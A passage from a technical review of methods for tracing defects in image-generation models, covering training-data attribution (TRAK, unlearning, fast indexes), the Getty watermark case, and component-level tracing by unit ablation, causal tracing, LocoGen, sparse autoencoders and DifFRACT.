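where $x_i$ is a training picture and $\Phi$ contains the vectors of all training pictures. The score is high if learning from $x_i$ would also have reduced the error on $\hat x$. The middle term discounts directions that many training pictures share, since those say little about any one of them.

Georgiev and colleagues adapted TRAK to individual denoising steps because features tend to form within a short part of the process. At each step, they scored the training pictures by their influence on the finished picture predicted at that point. In the small model, for example, the chance of ending up with a horse rose steeply between steps 650 and 500, counting down from 1,000. Attribution at those steps is therefore more likely to find the pictures that led to a horse than attribution of the finished picture, which combines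 the influences on all its features. In principle, a developer could do the same at the step where a hand goes wrong.

To check the scores, they used the linear datamodelling score (LDS). They drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained five models on each, and measured how well each model could denoise the predicted picture. For each half $S_m$, they also added up the attribution scores of the pictures in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the measured outcomes and these sums:

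$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(S_m)\big\}_m,\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i\Big\}_m\Big).$$

A value of 1 would mean that the scores ranked all the halves correctly. The test takes 500 training runs per dataset, but researchers can reuse the models for any number of generated pictures and attribution methods. On both small photographs (CIFAR-10) and captioned ones (MS COCO), only TRAK made useful predictions throughout the denoising process. Pixel similarity did well on the small photographs, especially in the early steps.

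The LDS uses random halves of the training data and assumes that influences add up. A developer who wants to delete particular pictures needs a more direct test, so Georgiev and colleagues also removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 highest-scoring training pictures for each of 50 outputs and retrained the model. They then used the retrained model for only 100 of the 1,000 steps when generating each output. This changed the outputs more than removing the most similar training pictures did.

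Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, object to carrying TRAK over to diffusion models in this way. A denoiser's output is a whole array of numbers, and the error reduces it to a distance from the true noise. Two models can be equally far from the truth in different directions. In a one-number example, suppose the true noise is 0, the original model estimates 1, and the model retrained without picture $i$ estimates −1. Both have a squared error of 1, so picture $i$ would seem to have had no influence. Lin and colleagues instead compare the two models' estimates with each other:

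$$\tau_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\,\big\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(\hat x_t,t)-\varepsilon_{\theta_{-i}}(\hat x_t,t)\big\rVert^2 .$$

In the example, this gives 4. They estimate the retrained model's output from gradients, so the method doesn't require retraining.

Their argument also helps to explain why an earlier variant, D-TRAK, worked better when its developers replaced the error with the squared size of the estimated noise, although they had no theoretical reason for the change. According to Lin and colleagues, the change helps because it removes the true noise from the comparison, but it still reduces the output to one number. They report a higher LDS for their own score than for TRAK and D-TRAK on several datasets and models. The score's drawback for tracing defects is that a squared distance can't be negative, so it shows how much a picture mattered but not whether the picture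 pushed the model towards the defect or away from it.

### Forgetting the generated picture

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, turned the problem round. Instead of removing training pictures and checking the generated one, they made the model forget the generated picture and checked which training pictures it forgot as well. The forgetting step raises the error on the generated picture:

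$$\theta_{-\hat x} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat x;\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $N$ is the number of training pictures, and $F$ (the Fisher information matrix) estimates how much the rest of the training data depends on each weight. Multiplying by $F^{-1}$ keeps the changes small where other pictures would suffer. The score of a training picture is the rise in its own error:

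$$\tau_i = \mathcal{L}(x_i;\theta_{-\hat x}) - \mathcal{L}(x_i;\theta).$$

The method needs only one round of forgetting per generated picture, but it must then measure the error on every training picture. Changing only the weights that produce the keys and values in cross-attention worked better than changing all of them. Without $F$, the training pictures the method picked were no more influential than random ones.

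The researchers tested this by retraining from scratch. They took 110 pictures generated by a model trained on the 118,287 pictures in MS COCO. For each one, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training pictures that a method ranked highest, trained a new model, and checked how well it could still produce the generated picture. Testing all three removal sizes took 330 training runs per method.

Forgetting takes more than two hours per generated picture, so Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues trained a search index to approximate its results (*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, 2025). They first improved the forgetting method with a better approximation of $F$, then used it to rank 10,000 candidate training pictures for each of 5,000 generated ones. They trained a small network on these rankings to turn pictures and their captions into vectors, so that influential training pictures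 lie close to the generated picture. Attribution then only requires a search for the nearest vectors, which takes about 0.02 seconds. This is roughly 2,500 times faster than D-TRAK and 400,000 times faster than forgetting.

The table compares the methods in the retraining test. The error columns show how much the error on the generated picture rose, in thousandths. The similarity column compares the original picture with the one the retrained model generated from the same noise, so a lower value means a bigger change. CLIP and DINO similarity use features from two general-purpose image networks.

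| How the method chose the pictures | Rise in error, 500 removed | Rise in error, 4,000 removed | Similarity, 4,000 removed | Time per generated picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.79 | – |
| Pixel similarity | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.77 | 0.6 seconds |
| CLIP similarity | 4.2 | 6.4 | 0.68 | 0.01 seconds |
| DINO similarity | 4.8 | 8.1 | 0.63 | 0.01 seconds |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 7.1 | 0.75 | 3.8 minutes |
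| TRAK at a single step (Georgiev and colleagues) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 0.75 | 3.6 minutes |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 9.6 | 0.64 | 47 seconds |
| Forgetting | 5.6 | 9.8 | 0.64 | 2.3 hours |
| Forgetting, improved | 5.8 | 10.7 | 0.58 | 2.3 hours |
| Fast index | 5.3 | 9.4 | 0.61 | 0.02 seconds |

Even removing training pictures at random raises the error by 3.5, because a retrained model never reproduces the original model's output exactly. Removing the 500 pictures chosen by the improved forgetting method raised the error above that baseline by about three times as much as removing the 500 chosen by CLIP similarity. The fast index kept most of this advantage.

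DINO similarity did surprisingly well, finding more influential pictures than either version of TRAK when 4,000 were removed. So similarity is a poor definition of influence but can be a decent way to find it if the features are good. The single-step version of TRAK was at some disadvantage because it considered only one denoising step, while the test averaged the error over many. Training the similarity measures on the 2023 benchmark hardly improved them. When 500 pictures were removed, error rose by 4.4 with the trained version of CLIP and 4.2 with the original, and by 4.8 with both versions of DINO. This supports the suspicion that a freshly added photograph is a special case.

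These tests measure whether the model forgets a picture as a whole, and none of them count defects. If removing 500 training pictures changes the violinist's face, her coat and the door, the attribution passes even if her fingers are still fused. A developer would need to generate pictures with many seeds before and after the removal and compare the defect rates.

The scale is also far below that of current models. MOSS-Image was trained on 3 billion pictures, about 25,000 times as many as MS COCO contains. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, repeated retraining was too expensive, so the 2025 study checked only whether the index agreed with the slower method it was imitating, which can't show that either is right.

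On Stable Diffusion, the index needed captions as well as picture features to imitate the slower method well, and picture features alone did much worse. The researchers conclude that the slower method's scores follow caption similarity more closely on this model. That could make defects harder to trace, because captions seldom mention a stamp or a bad hand. The candidates also came from a search for similar pictures, so neither method could find an influential picture that looked nothing like the output.

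A more serious limitation for a developer is that the index learns only the order of the training pictures, so it doesn't show whether their influence is concentrated or spread out. It would list 500 pictures whether a stamp came from 200 photographs or 20 million. Deleting the pictures at the top of the list might remove the stamp in the first case but would hardly affect it in the second.

Newer methods have further reduced the computation needed. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, also trained a fast method to imitate a slow one. The fast version reads the diffusion model's internal activations and ranks training pictures within milliseconds, using four to five orders of magnitude less computation per picture. They report that it keeps most of the slow version's accuracy in counterfactual tests on CIFAR-10,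 MS COCO and a collection of artworks. Both versions also apply to flow matching, the direction-based form of training that many newer models use. Work on unlearning also continues, for instance in *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026).

### Attributing one region

A developer who has marked the violinist's hand with a defect map would want to find the training pictures that influenced the hand alone. Most attribution methods can be restricted to a region by measuring the error only inside it. Georgiev and colleagues did this with manually drawn masks and found training pictures relevant to the masked object. Wang and colleagues applied their forgetting method separately to a motorcycle and a stop sign in the same picture, and got different training pictures for each. Both results are illustrations, and testing them would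 require removing the training pictures identified for the stop sign, retraining, and checking that the sign changed more than the motorcycle did.

In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) compare patches of the generated picture with patches of the training pictures, without using a model. They weight the comparisons using Kamb and Ganguli's theory of pictures assembled from patches. For each training picture, they add up its best matches over all positions and several noise levels. They also compare smaller versions of the pictures to capture larger structures. They report results close to those of gradient methods and much better than those of earlier methods that didn't use the model.

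This method matches parts of a training picture to parts of the output, and it works for closed models if the training data are available. But it would give two models trained on the same pictures the same scores for the same output, even if one nearly always drew hands well and the other didn't. It can therefore suggest where a patch may have come from, but not why a particular model failed.

In *Region-Level Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that takes a prompt, the picture generated from it with one object marked, and a training picture. The detector draws a box around the part of the training picture that contributed to the object and gives it a score. As in the 2023 benchmark, the researchers knew the right answers because they had fine-tuned the model on chosen pictures, so the same doubts apply.

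On a test set with a wide range of objects, Nguyen and colleagues' detector ranked the right training picture first only 9.7% of the time, though this was about twice as often as the object-counting network they built it from (4.9%). Box accuracy rose from 43% to 72%. The detector seems better at finding the relevant object within a picture than at finding the right picture.

The detector processes five training pictures per second on an older graphics card. At that speed, a single card would need about two and a half years to search 400 million pictures, so the researchers suggest first discarding unrelated pictures with a faster method. The detector also handles only objects, so it could not trace an odd texture or a seam between two fused hands.

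Some features are not confined to one region of an image, so other methods try to separate them by meaning. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a method that learns how much each group of a model's weights should count towards the attribution, with separate settings for subject, style and background. For a watercolour of a Pokémon in a bamboo forest, it could then list different training pictures for the creature, the watercolour style and the forest. This may suit defects that cover the whole frame, such as an unwanted greyscale tint.

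### Defects with no source picture

All of these methods divide influence among the pictures in the training set. If a defect arises because something is missing from that set, there is no source picture to find, but the methods will still rank some pictures at the top.

Training images can influence a defective picture without causing the defect. Aithal and colleagues' model, for example, drew some hands with extra fingers even though it had learned from clear photographs of hands. Attribution applied to one of those pictures would presumably return photographs of normal hands in a similar pose. Those photographs did influence the picture, since the model could hardly have drawn a hand without them. But deleting them would leave the model with fewer good examples, so the defect rate might well rise.

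Rare combinations have a similar problem. When a prompt for a blue pizza gives a red one, the most influential pictures are probably of red pizzas. Nothing is wrong with those pictures, but the training set may contain too few pizzas in other colours. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which attributes single concepts instead of whole pictures, tests a model trained on coloured shapes with every red triangle left out. It generates familiar and unfamiliar combinations and counts an attribution as correct if the top training pictures contain the concept in question. For a red triangle, a method can correctly return other red shapes and triangles in other colours, but it cannot return red triangles because the training set has none.

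Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a photograph of a toy seen from above, and the model then drew the toy in unnatural positions. They attribute this to the unclear view of the toy in training. The photograph itself isn't at fault, so although their detector could locate the toy, a developer would also have to realise that the toy's other sides were missing.

To test whether missing data cause a defect, a developer has to add pictures instead of removing them. The developer could train one model with extra photographs of people holding instruments and another with the same number of unrelated photographs, then compare their defect rates. A similar test could show whether rare content explains the gaps that Bohacek and colleagues found.

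### The stock-agency watermarks

Watermarks should be among the easiest defects to trace, because a watermark can contain the name of its source. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated images with the watermarks of Getty Images, a photo agency, and its iStock service. Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind the model, in January 2023, and the High Court handed down its judgment, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), on 4 November 2025.

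Getty argued that the watermarks infringed its trade marks and won part of this claim. Katten's *Getty Images v Stability AI* says the findings were confined to specific examples of pictures with iStock and Getty Images watermarks from early versions of the model. *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims*, by Bird & Bird, the law firm that represented Stability AI, quotes a description of the findings as "extremely limited".

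The generated pictures carried Getty's watermarks, and the model's training sets included Getty's images (Mishcon de Reya, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2025). The watermarks would be hard to explain unless the training data contained watermarked photographs. The developer can infer this without using gradients.

This evidence doesn't show which photographs were responsible or how many there were. It also doesn't show whether the watermarks would have appeared without the images on Getty's own websites, since other sites may have published stamped copies. Testing the effect of stamped pictures would require training the same model without any of them and counting the watermarks in its output. Removing only the images from Getty's websites would test a narrower claim, and the watermarks might persist.

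The court's findings cover only early versions of the model, which is limited evidence that better filtering of the training data reduced the watermarks. If later versions do produce fewer watermarks, filtering is a plausible reason, but successive versions can also differ in their text encoders, captions and resolution. To isolate the effect of filtering, a developer would have to compare two models that differ only in the filter. The findings also concern only the particular pictures the court examined, so they can't provide a defect rate for any version or show that a later version never produces watermarks.

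The court rejected a separate copyright claim because the model's weights do not store Getty's photographs and so are not infringing copies of them. A photograph can still influence the weights without being stored in them, so searching the model for a copy of the stamp may not reveal where it came from. For watermarks, the developer can skip tracing each output back to its sources and simply run a watermark detector over the training set, which finds the stamped pictures as long as it recognises the stamp. Searching the training set doesn't work for the violinist's fused fingers if all its photographs of hands are normal.

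## Tracing a defect to a component of the model

If the training pictures don't explain the violinist's fused fingers, the developer can look for the part of the model that produces them. The denoiser is the obvious component to suspect because it draws the hand, but it is also the hardest to examine. Testing the parts around it first makes sense because those tests are quick and need few special tools.

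### Ruling out the other components

To test the image autoencoder, the developer takes a real photograph in which a violinist's hand is about as small as in the defective picture, compresses it, and expands it again without running the denoiser. If the fingers come back blurred or fused, the autoencoder can't preserve details of that size, and changing the prompt or the denoiser won't help much. The most familiar example of this problem is garbled small lettering. If the fingers survive, the autoencoder is probably not the cause, but it can't be ruled out, because a denoiser can produce latents unlike those of any real photograph, and the autoencoder may expand these less well.

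The next test is to read the rewritten prompt. If it puts the bow in both of the violinist's hands, the developer can correct it and pass it straight to the text encoder. The developer can also run the original prompt without rewriting, because a long description can be accurate but hard to draw. OpenAI warns that high values of its planning setting can introduce unwanted changes, which suggests that the rewriting stage causes problems in practice. Both tests require comparing defect rates over many seeds.

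The text encoder may split an unusual name into fragments that give little idea of its spelling, or cut off the end of a long prompt. The developer can find both problems by listing the fragments. The developer can also check whether the encoder preserves a distinction by comparing its vectors for two prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red door" and "a blue door". If the vectors are nearly identical, the denoiser has almost no way to tell the prompts apart, but if they clearly differ, it received the information and may not have used it. Liu and colleagues suspected the encoder in the case of the missing cat, but neither their comparison of models nor Wu and Summa's forecasts of wrong attributes could establish it as the cause.

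Finally, the developer can keep the seed and vary the number of denoising steps, the guidance strength and the sampling method. More steps helped with Aithal and colleagues' stray points but not with Cao and colleagues' score traps, so changing these settings fixes only some defects. If a defect persists through all these tests, the denoiser is the most likely remaining cause.

### Switching off units in GANs

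Researchers first traced defects to individual components in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass, and it learns to produce pictures that a second network classifies as real. Each layer of the generator contains many units, often 512, and each unit produces a small map of its activity across the picture.

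In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for units whose maps matched the outlines of a kind of object in the picture, such as trees. A match could be a coincidence, so they also switched the units off or forced them on and measured whether trees disappeared or appeared. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), they averaged this effect over all locations and pictures.

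GAN Dissection treated defects as another kind of object. It identified the responsible units by inspecting the pictures in which each unit was most active. It also automated the search by generating 200,000 pictures and calculating, for each unit, the FID of the 10,000 that activated it most. Units with a high FID were suspected of causing defects, and switching off the 20 highest-scoring units improved the generator's overall FID.

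Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found that this search could pick the wrong units. In a generator of churches, the unit with the fifth-highest FID out of 512 was most active in pictures that looked natural. They instead labelled 2,000 pictures as normal or defective, trained a classifier on them, and used a heat map to find the area on which the classifier had based its decision. A unit's defect score is its average overlap with that area:

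$$\mathrm{DS}_u = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\frac{|A_u(x)\cap L(x)|}{|A_u(x)\cup L(x)|}.$$

Here $X$ is the set of defective pictures, $A_u(x)$ is the area where unit $u$ is most active, and $L(x)$ is the area from the heat map. The first version of the method switched off the 20 highest-scoring units in one layer. The second weakened the highest-scoring 20% of units in each of several early layers, which was meant to remove defects with fewer side effects. The table shows the FID of 1,000 defective pictures before and after each correction. The last column gives the FID of 1,000 normal pictures from the same generator.

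| Pictures | Uncorrected | Random units | Units chosen by FID | Units chosen by overlap, one layer | Units chosen by overlap, several layers | Normal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 46.95 | 53.43 | 40.66 | 32.82 | 23.96 | 22.37 |
| Faces | 36.16 | 42.10 | 44.37 | 35.40 | 34.71 | 29.80 |
| Bedrooms | 61.17 | 67.46 | 48.48 | 44.93 | 40.71 | 29.15 |

Ablating random units made the pictures worse in every case, so the choice of units matters. The correction worked best on churches and barely improved the FID of faces, where choosing units by FID was worse than choosing them at random.

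People then judged 500 corrected pictures of each kind and considered 53% of the faces, 54.5% of the churches and 46.8% of the bedrooms normal. Some of these were probably borderline cases that people would have judged normal on a second look without correction, but the FID results make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect.

The method also had side effects. It sometimes removed a person's glasses along with a defect in the background, changed the structure of a church, or turned a face to a different angle. Switching off the top 20 units did not fix texture errors in churches, but switching off 15 related units that the researchers picked by hand did. Switching off more units shrank a stain in the sky of one picture but also spoiled the trees and the building.

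In *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) looked for the source of defects without using labels or classifiers. They suspected that defects come from neurons (here, single positions in a unit's map) that are rarely active. They estimated how often each neuron was active across 30,000 pictures, then switched off those active in at most 30% of the pictures. Doing this in three early layers of StyleGAN2, a face generator, lowered the FID of 1,300 defective pictures from 48.9 to 29.6. Removing a random 30% of the active neurons in the same layers raised it to 178.0.

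This control is less convincing in the first layer, where removing random neurons gave an FID of 43.5 and removing rare ones gave 44.9. The result also depended heavily on the settings. Including a fourth layer raised the FID to 39.2, and removing all neurons active in up to 70% of pictures raised it to 277.7.

Rare neurons also contribute to variety. Pictures of faces with the most rare neurons active were less realistic than those with the fewest, but covered more of the range of real photographs. Removing the neurons often removed an object instead of repairing it. Choi and colleagues treated stray hands in portraits as defects, and counted the disappearance of distorted hands as a success. Removing a hand may improve a portrait, but it would not repair a picture of someone playing the violin.

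Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, report a clearer failure. They looked for neurons that were highly active only within a small range of the random input. Pictures with many of these neurons usually scored lower on realism, so counting them helped to find bad pictures. Weakening the corresponding units improved the average realism score for faces but lowered it for bedrooms (1.017 to 1.002) and churches (1.012 to 1.000). A unit can therefore help to identify a defective picture even if suppressing it makes the picture worse.

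These four studies tested their methods on visible defects, which is unusual in research on tracing. But the generators took no prompts, and most produced only one kind of picture. A GAN also uses each layer once per picture, whereas a denoiser reuses its layers at every step, so a component that causes a defect at an early step may be harmless or useful at a later one.

### Causal tracing

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used causal tracing to find which layers of Stable Diffusion contribute a given attribute. The method compares three runs of the model on a prompt, such as one asking for a house in the style of Van Gogh.

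The researchers first run the model normally and store the activity of every layer. In the second run, they add random noise to the word vectors for "Van Gogh", so the picture loses the style. The third run uses the same corrupted vectors, but at every denoising step the researchers copy in the activity of one layer from the first run. If the style returns, that layer carries enough information to produce it. They repeat the third run for each layer and compare the results using CLIP-Score, which measures how well a picture matches a caption.

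In the U-Net, many of the 70 layers could restore an attribute, and which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer, through which parts of the picture exchange information, mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers had little effect, which surprised the researchers because the prompt enters the U-Net through them. However, one cross-attention layer in the middle of the network mattered for actions.

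The result was much simpler for the text encoder, where only the first self-attention layer could restore an attribute, at the position of the subject's last word ("Gogh" in this example). Basu and colleagues used this location in DiffQuickFix, their method for editing what the model has learned.

Causal tracing starts from a successful run, so Basu and colleagues largely left out counts and viewpoints, which Stable Diffusion often got wrong even in unaltered runs. Someone tracing a defect has a failed run and needs a successful one to compare it with. For the missing cat, that could be "a cat and fish" with the same seed as "a cat fighting fish". They could then copy one layer at a time from the successful run into the failed one and see which layer brings the cat back. Fused fingers are harder to trace because no small change of wording reliably gives a good hand. A different seed usually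 puts the hand somewhere else, so copying a layer between seeds would change the composition as well as the fingers.

### Why the method failed on newer models, and LocoGen

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated causal tracing on more models. They again found a single decisive layer in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in those of SDXL or DeepFloyd. They concluded that such a layer occurs only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. SDXL combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5. In the U-Nets, only about 5% of SDXL's layers could restore an attribute, and none of DeepFloyd's layers had a strong effect.

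Copying a single layer restores the attribute only if that layer is sufficient by itself. If two layers each carry half of what the model needs, copying either one alone will fail, so a negative result doesn't mean that the information is missing.

The researchers therefore developed LocoGen, which gives different cross-attention layers different prompts. Most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few neighbouring ones receive "a house in the style of painting". If the style disappears, those few layers control it. LocoGen tests each layer alone, then larger groups of neighbouring layers, until changing one group's prompt has a large enough effect on CLIP-Score. Considering only neighbours keeps the search manageable. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are 66 groups of five neighbours, compared with about 12 million groups of any five layers. But LocoGen will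 miss an attribute that depends on two layers far apart.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the sixth and seventh layers controlled objects and facts (such as who the British monarch is), and the eighth and ninth controlled style. In SDXL, style depended on the 45th to 47th layers and objects on the 15th to 19th. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from Midjourney, had the same locations as version 1.5, which suggests that the locations depend more on the architecture than on the fine-tuning data. In DeepFloyd, the location varied with the prompt, starting at the sixth layer for the British monarch and at the twelfth for the US president. The layers found for one prompt may therefore not apply to another, even when both prompts ask for the same kind of thing.

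LocoGen's results do not contradict the earlier finding that cross-attention layers hardly matter, because a layer can be necessary for an attribute without being sufficient for it. Causal tracing tests whether one layer can bring an attribute back when the rest of the model has a corrupted prompt, whereas LocoGen tests whether a few layers can remove it when the rest have the right prompt.

Basu and colleagues tested both methods on things a prompt can name, including objects, styles and facts, but not on visible defects. They also used the locations LocoGen found for another editing method, LocoEdit. If a watermark appears only when the prompt contains "press photo", a developer could use LocoGen to give a few layers a prompt without the word "press". This would show where the phrase takes effect, but other layers might draw the lettering.

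### Learned features in diffusion transformers

LocoGen needs separate cross-attention layers, which most newer models don't have. Much of the recent work on transformers instead looks for features with sparse autoencoders, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Bohacek and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to finished pictures, but one can also apply it to the denoiser's own activity:

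$$z = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Here $x$ is the activity at one position in the picture, $\phi$ is a function that sets most values to zero, and $z$ contains the features' activity. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat x$. A researcher can then change a feature during generation and see how the picture changes. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov note in *DifFRACT* (2026) that Shabalin and colleagues (2025) had already found interpretable features in FLUX that could be used for this.

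In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how well such features work as controls. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two transformers that generate an image in a single step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. For each feature, they collected the 64 image patches that activated it most, each from a different image, and averaged the patches' embeddings in a space shared by images and text. A user can then search for a feature with a phrase such as "red dress". The match may be a feature for dresses in general, so D-Scope can also subtract the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" and search with the result.

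D-Scope then adds the feature's direction to the model's activity within a chosen region:

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u .$$

Here $h_{t,p}$ is the activity at step $t$ and position $p$, $R(t)$ is the typical size of the activity at that step, and $\hat u$ is the feature's direction. The mask $M_p$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $\rho$ sets the strength. The prompt and seed stay the same.

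The test covered 1,000 cases in which an object should take on a new colour, material, texture, appearance or shape. As a baseline, Xu and colleagues used the full difference in activity between a picture made from the original prompt and one made from a prompt describing the desired result. With the best sparse autoencoder, a single feature achieved 86% of the improvement from this full difference on SANA-Sprint and 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt. These figures use the strength that worked best in each case, so a user who had to choose the strength in advance would probably see less improvement.

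The mask also did not confine the effect to the region, presumably because attention carries the change to other parts of the picture. For one feature, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 did not further improve the result inside the region but nearly doubled the change outside it. Subtracting "dress" from the search improved the result inside the region for every sparse autoencoder, but did not consistently limit the change outside it. A feature may respond only to red dresses and still change other things when someone adds its direction to the model.

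A sparse autoencoder that reproduces the model's activity well may still be of little use for tracing defects. One accounted for 99.97% of the variation in the activity while using only 1.5% of its features, but only 0.5% of the features sampled were active in the 64 pictures that D-Scope requires. This requirement would also make it hard to find a feature for a rare defect. Xu and colleagues tested ordinary attributes, not defects, so we don't know whether any of their features correspond to fused fingers.

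### Circuit tracing with DifFRACT

A feature that is active on a defect may only be passing on a mistake from an earlier layer. Checking this requires tracing features back through the network, which is difficult with sparse autoencoders because the features pass through the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and non-linearly. Mazur and colleagues replaced these layers with transcoders, networks that predict a layer's output from its input using a few active features. They trained 32 transcoders on FLUX.1[schnell], a version of FLUX that generates a picture in four steps, with one for the picture and one for the text in each of 16 blocks.

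DifFRACT starts from a target feature, such as one for red regions, at one position and one denoising step. It keeps the attention patterns and the scaling of the activity fixed at their values for the current picture. With the set of active features also fixed, the rest of the calculation becomes linear, and the contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to the target is

$$A_i = z_i\,(g \odot \gamma)^{\top} d_i ,$$

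where $z_i$ is the feature's activity, $d_i$ is the direction it adds, $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor, and $g$ shows how strongly the target responds to changes at that point. The contributions of all features, the original inputs and the transcoders' errors add up exactly to the target's input, apart from a constant. Repeating the calculation for the most important earlier features gives a graph of influences. One graph takes about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, and DifFRACT then drops the weakest connections.

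The text accounted for about 90% of the influence on picture features in the first of the four steps and about 5% in the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of the pictures, but suppressing them in the last two never did. A developer who wants to correct how a prompt affects the picture therefore has to intervene early.

Mazur and colleagues also used the graphs to study real failures, all of them cases where the image did not match the prompt. FLUX.1[schnell] often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. The graph for the red feature showed that text features for "white" counteracted it, but features associated with stop signs had a stronger effect in the opposite direction. Suppressing the red feature together with three of these associated features gave the requested colour for at least 26 of 30 seeds on each of three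 prompts.

In a fairer test, they suppressed the same number of features each time but chose the three companions differently. The table shows the results for eight prompts with 30 seeds each, judged by one annotator who didn't know which method had produced each picture.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
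| With the three most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| With the three that stood out most against a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| With the three most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| With three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph was not significantly better than the simpler method in the row above it at producing the right colour. The annotator judged that it destroyed fewer objects, but when a vision-language model judged the same pictures, the difference shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points and was no longer significant. The graph had a larger advantage on FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, although only the vision-language model judged those pictures. For a blue strawberry, the graph's features destroyed the object with every seed, perhaps because a strawberry is hard to recognise without its red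 colour.

These interventions were also much stronger than an ablation, which switches a feature off by multiplying its activity by 0. Mazur and colleagues multiplied it by −80. Such a large change may push the model into states that never occur in normal use, so it is weaker evidence of what the feature normally does. But in a control for another experiment, on reflections in water, they multiplied the activity of two features by −30. The graph had ranked both features as unimportant, and all 85 pictures stayed the same, so a strong intervention doesn't always have a visible effect.

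For other failures, the graph suggested a cause but not a working repair. When a prompt asked for five objects, text features for several numbers from two to eight were active, and the model drew 5.31 objects on average. Strengthening the features for "five" raised the average to 6.44, further from five. When the prompt was "a room without a cat", the text features for emptiness were active, but a cat usually appeared anyway. Strengthening these features raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, whereas suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat every time. The researchers also tried to make the model draw a bicycle with square wheels, but none of their interventions worked.

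They also studied colours that leak from one object to another. The graph for the blue feature in "a red apple and a blue cup" contained weak contributions from text features for "red". Strengthening these turned the blue object red in 25% of pictures across 16 similar prompts, but more often it turned the surroundings red. So the features can cause leakage when amplified. To show that they cause it in ordinary pictures, the researchers would have to suppress them in pictures where a colour had already leaked.

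A graph also leaves out much of the model, since the transcoders cover only the first 16 of FLUX.1[schnell]'s 57 blocks. Because DifFRACT keeps the attention patterns fixed, it can show that information moved from one position to another but not why. The examples came from an exploratory search of about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they can't show how often the method would succeed on a new failure.

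None of these experiments involved a deformed hand. Each graph explains a single feature, so to trace a deformed hand, a developer would first need a feature that is active on fused fingers but not on normal ones. The transcoders may not have learned such a feature, in which case the cause could be in the part of the activity that the graph doesn't explain with features. For features of the picture, the error terms alone make up 30% of the target's input, compared with 46% for all the earlier features in the graph.

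## Whether the located component is the right place to intervene

Suppose the developer does find a layer whose activity shows that the violinist's fingers are about to fuse. A developer who then changes that layer is assuming that the component where a failure is easiest to read is also the best place to repair it. In many tracing studies, the researchers edit the component they found and the output changes. This seems to confirm the assumption, but it can't rule out that the same edit would have worked equally well, or better, somewhere else.

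Research on language models gives a reason to doubt that the located component is the right place to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used causal tracing to find where GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, held each of 652 facts. They then edited the weights of different layers to replace each fact with a false one. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The tracing results had little variation left to explain, because average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. This high success rate is also a reason for doubt, since it means an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact.

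The location can also change with the wording. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed a language model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the phrasing of the sentence.

For image models, the best evidence comes from two kinds of failure: copied training images and objects in the wrong colour.

### Switching off memorised images

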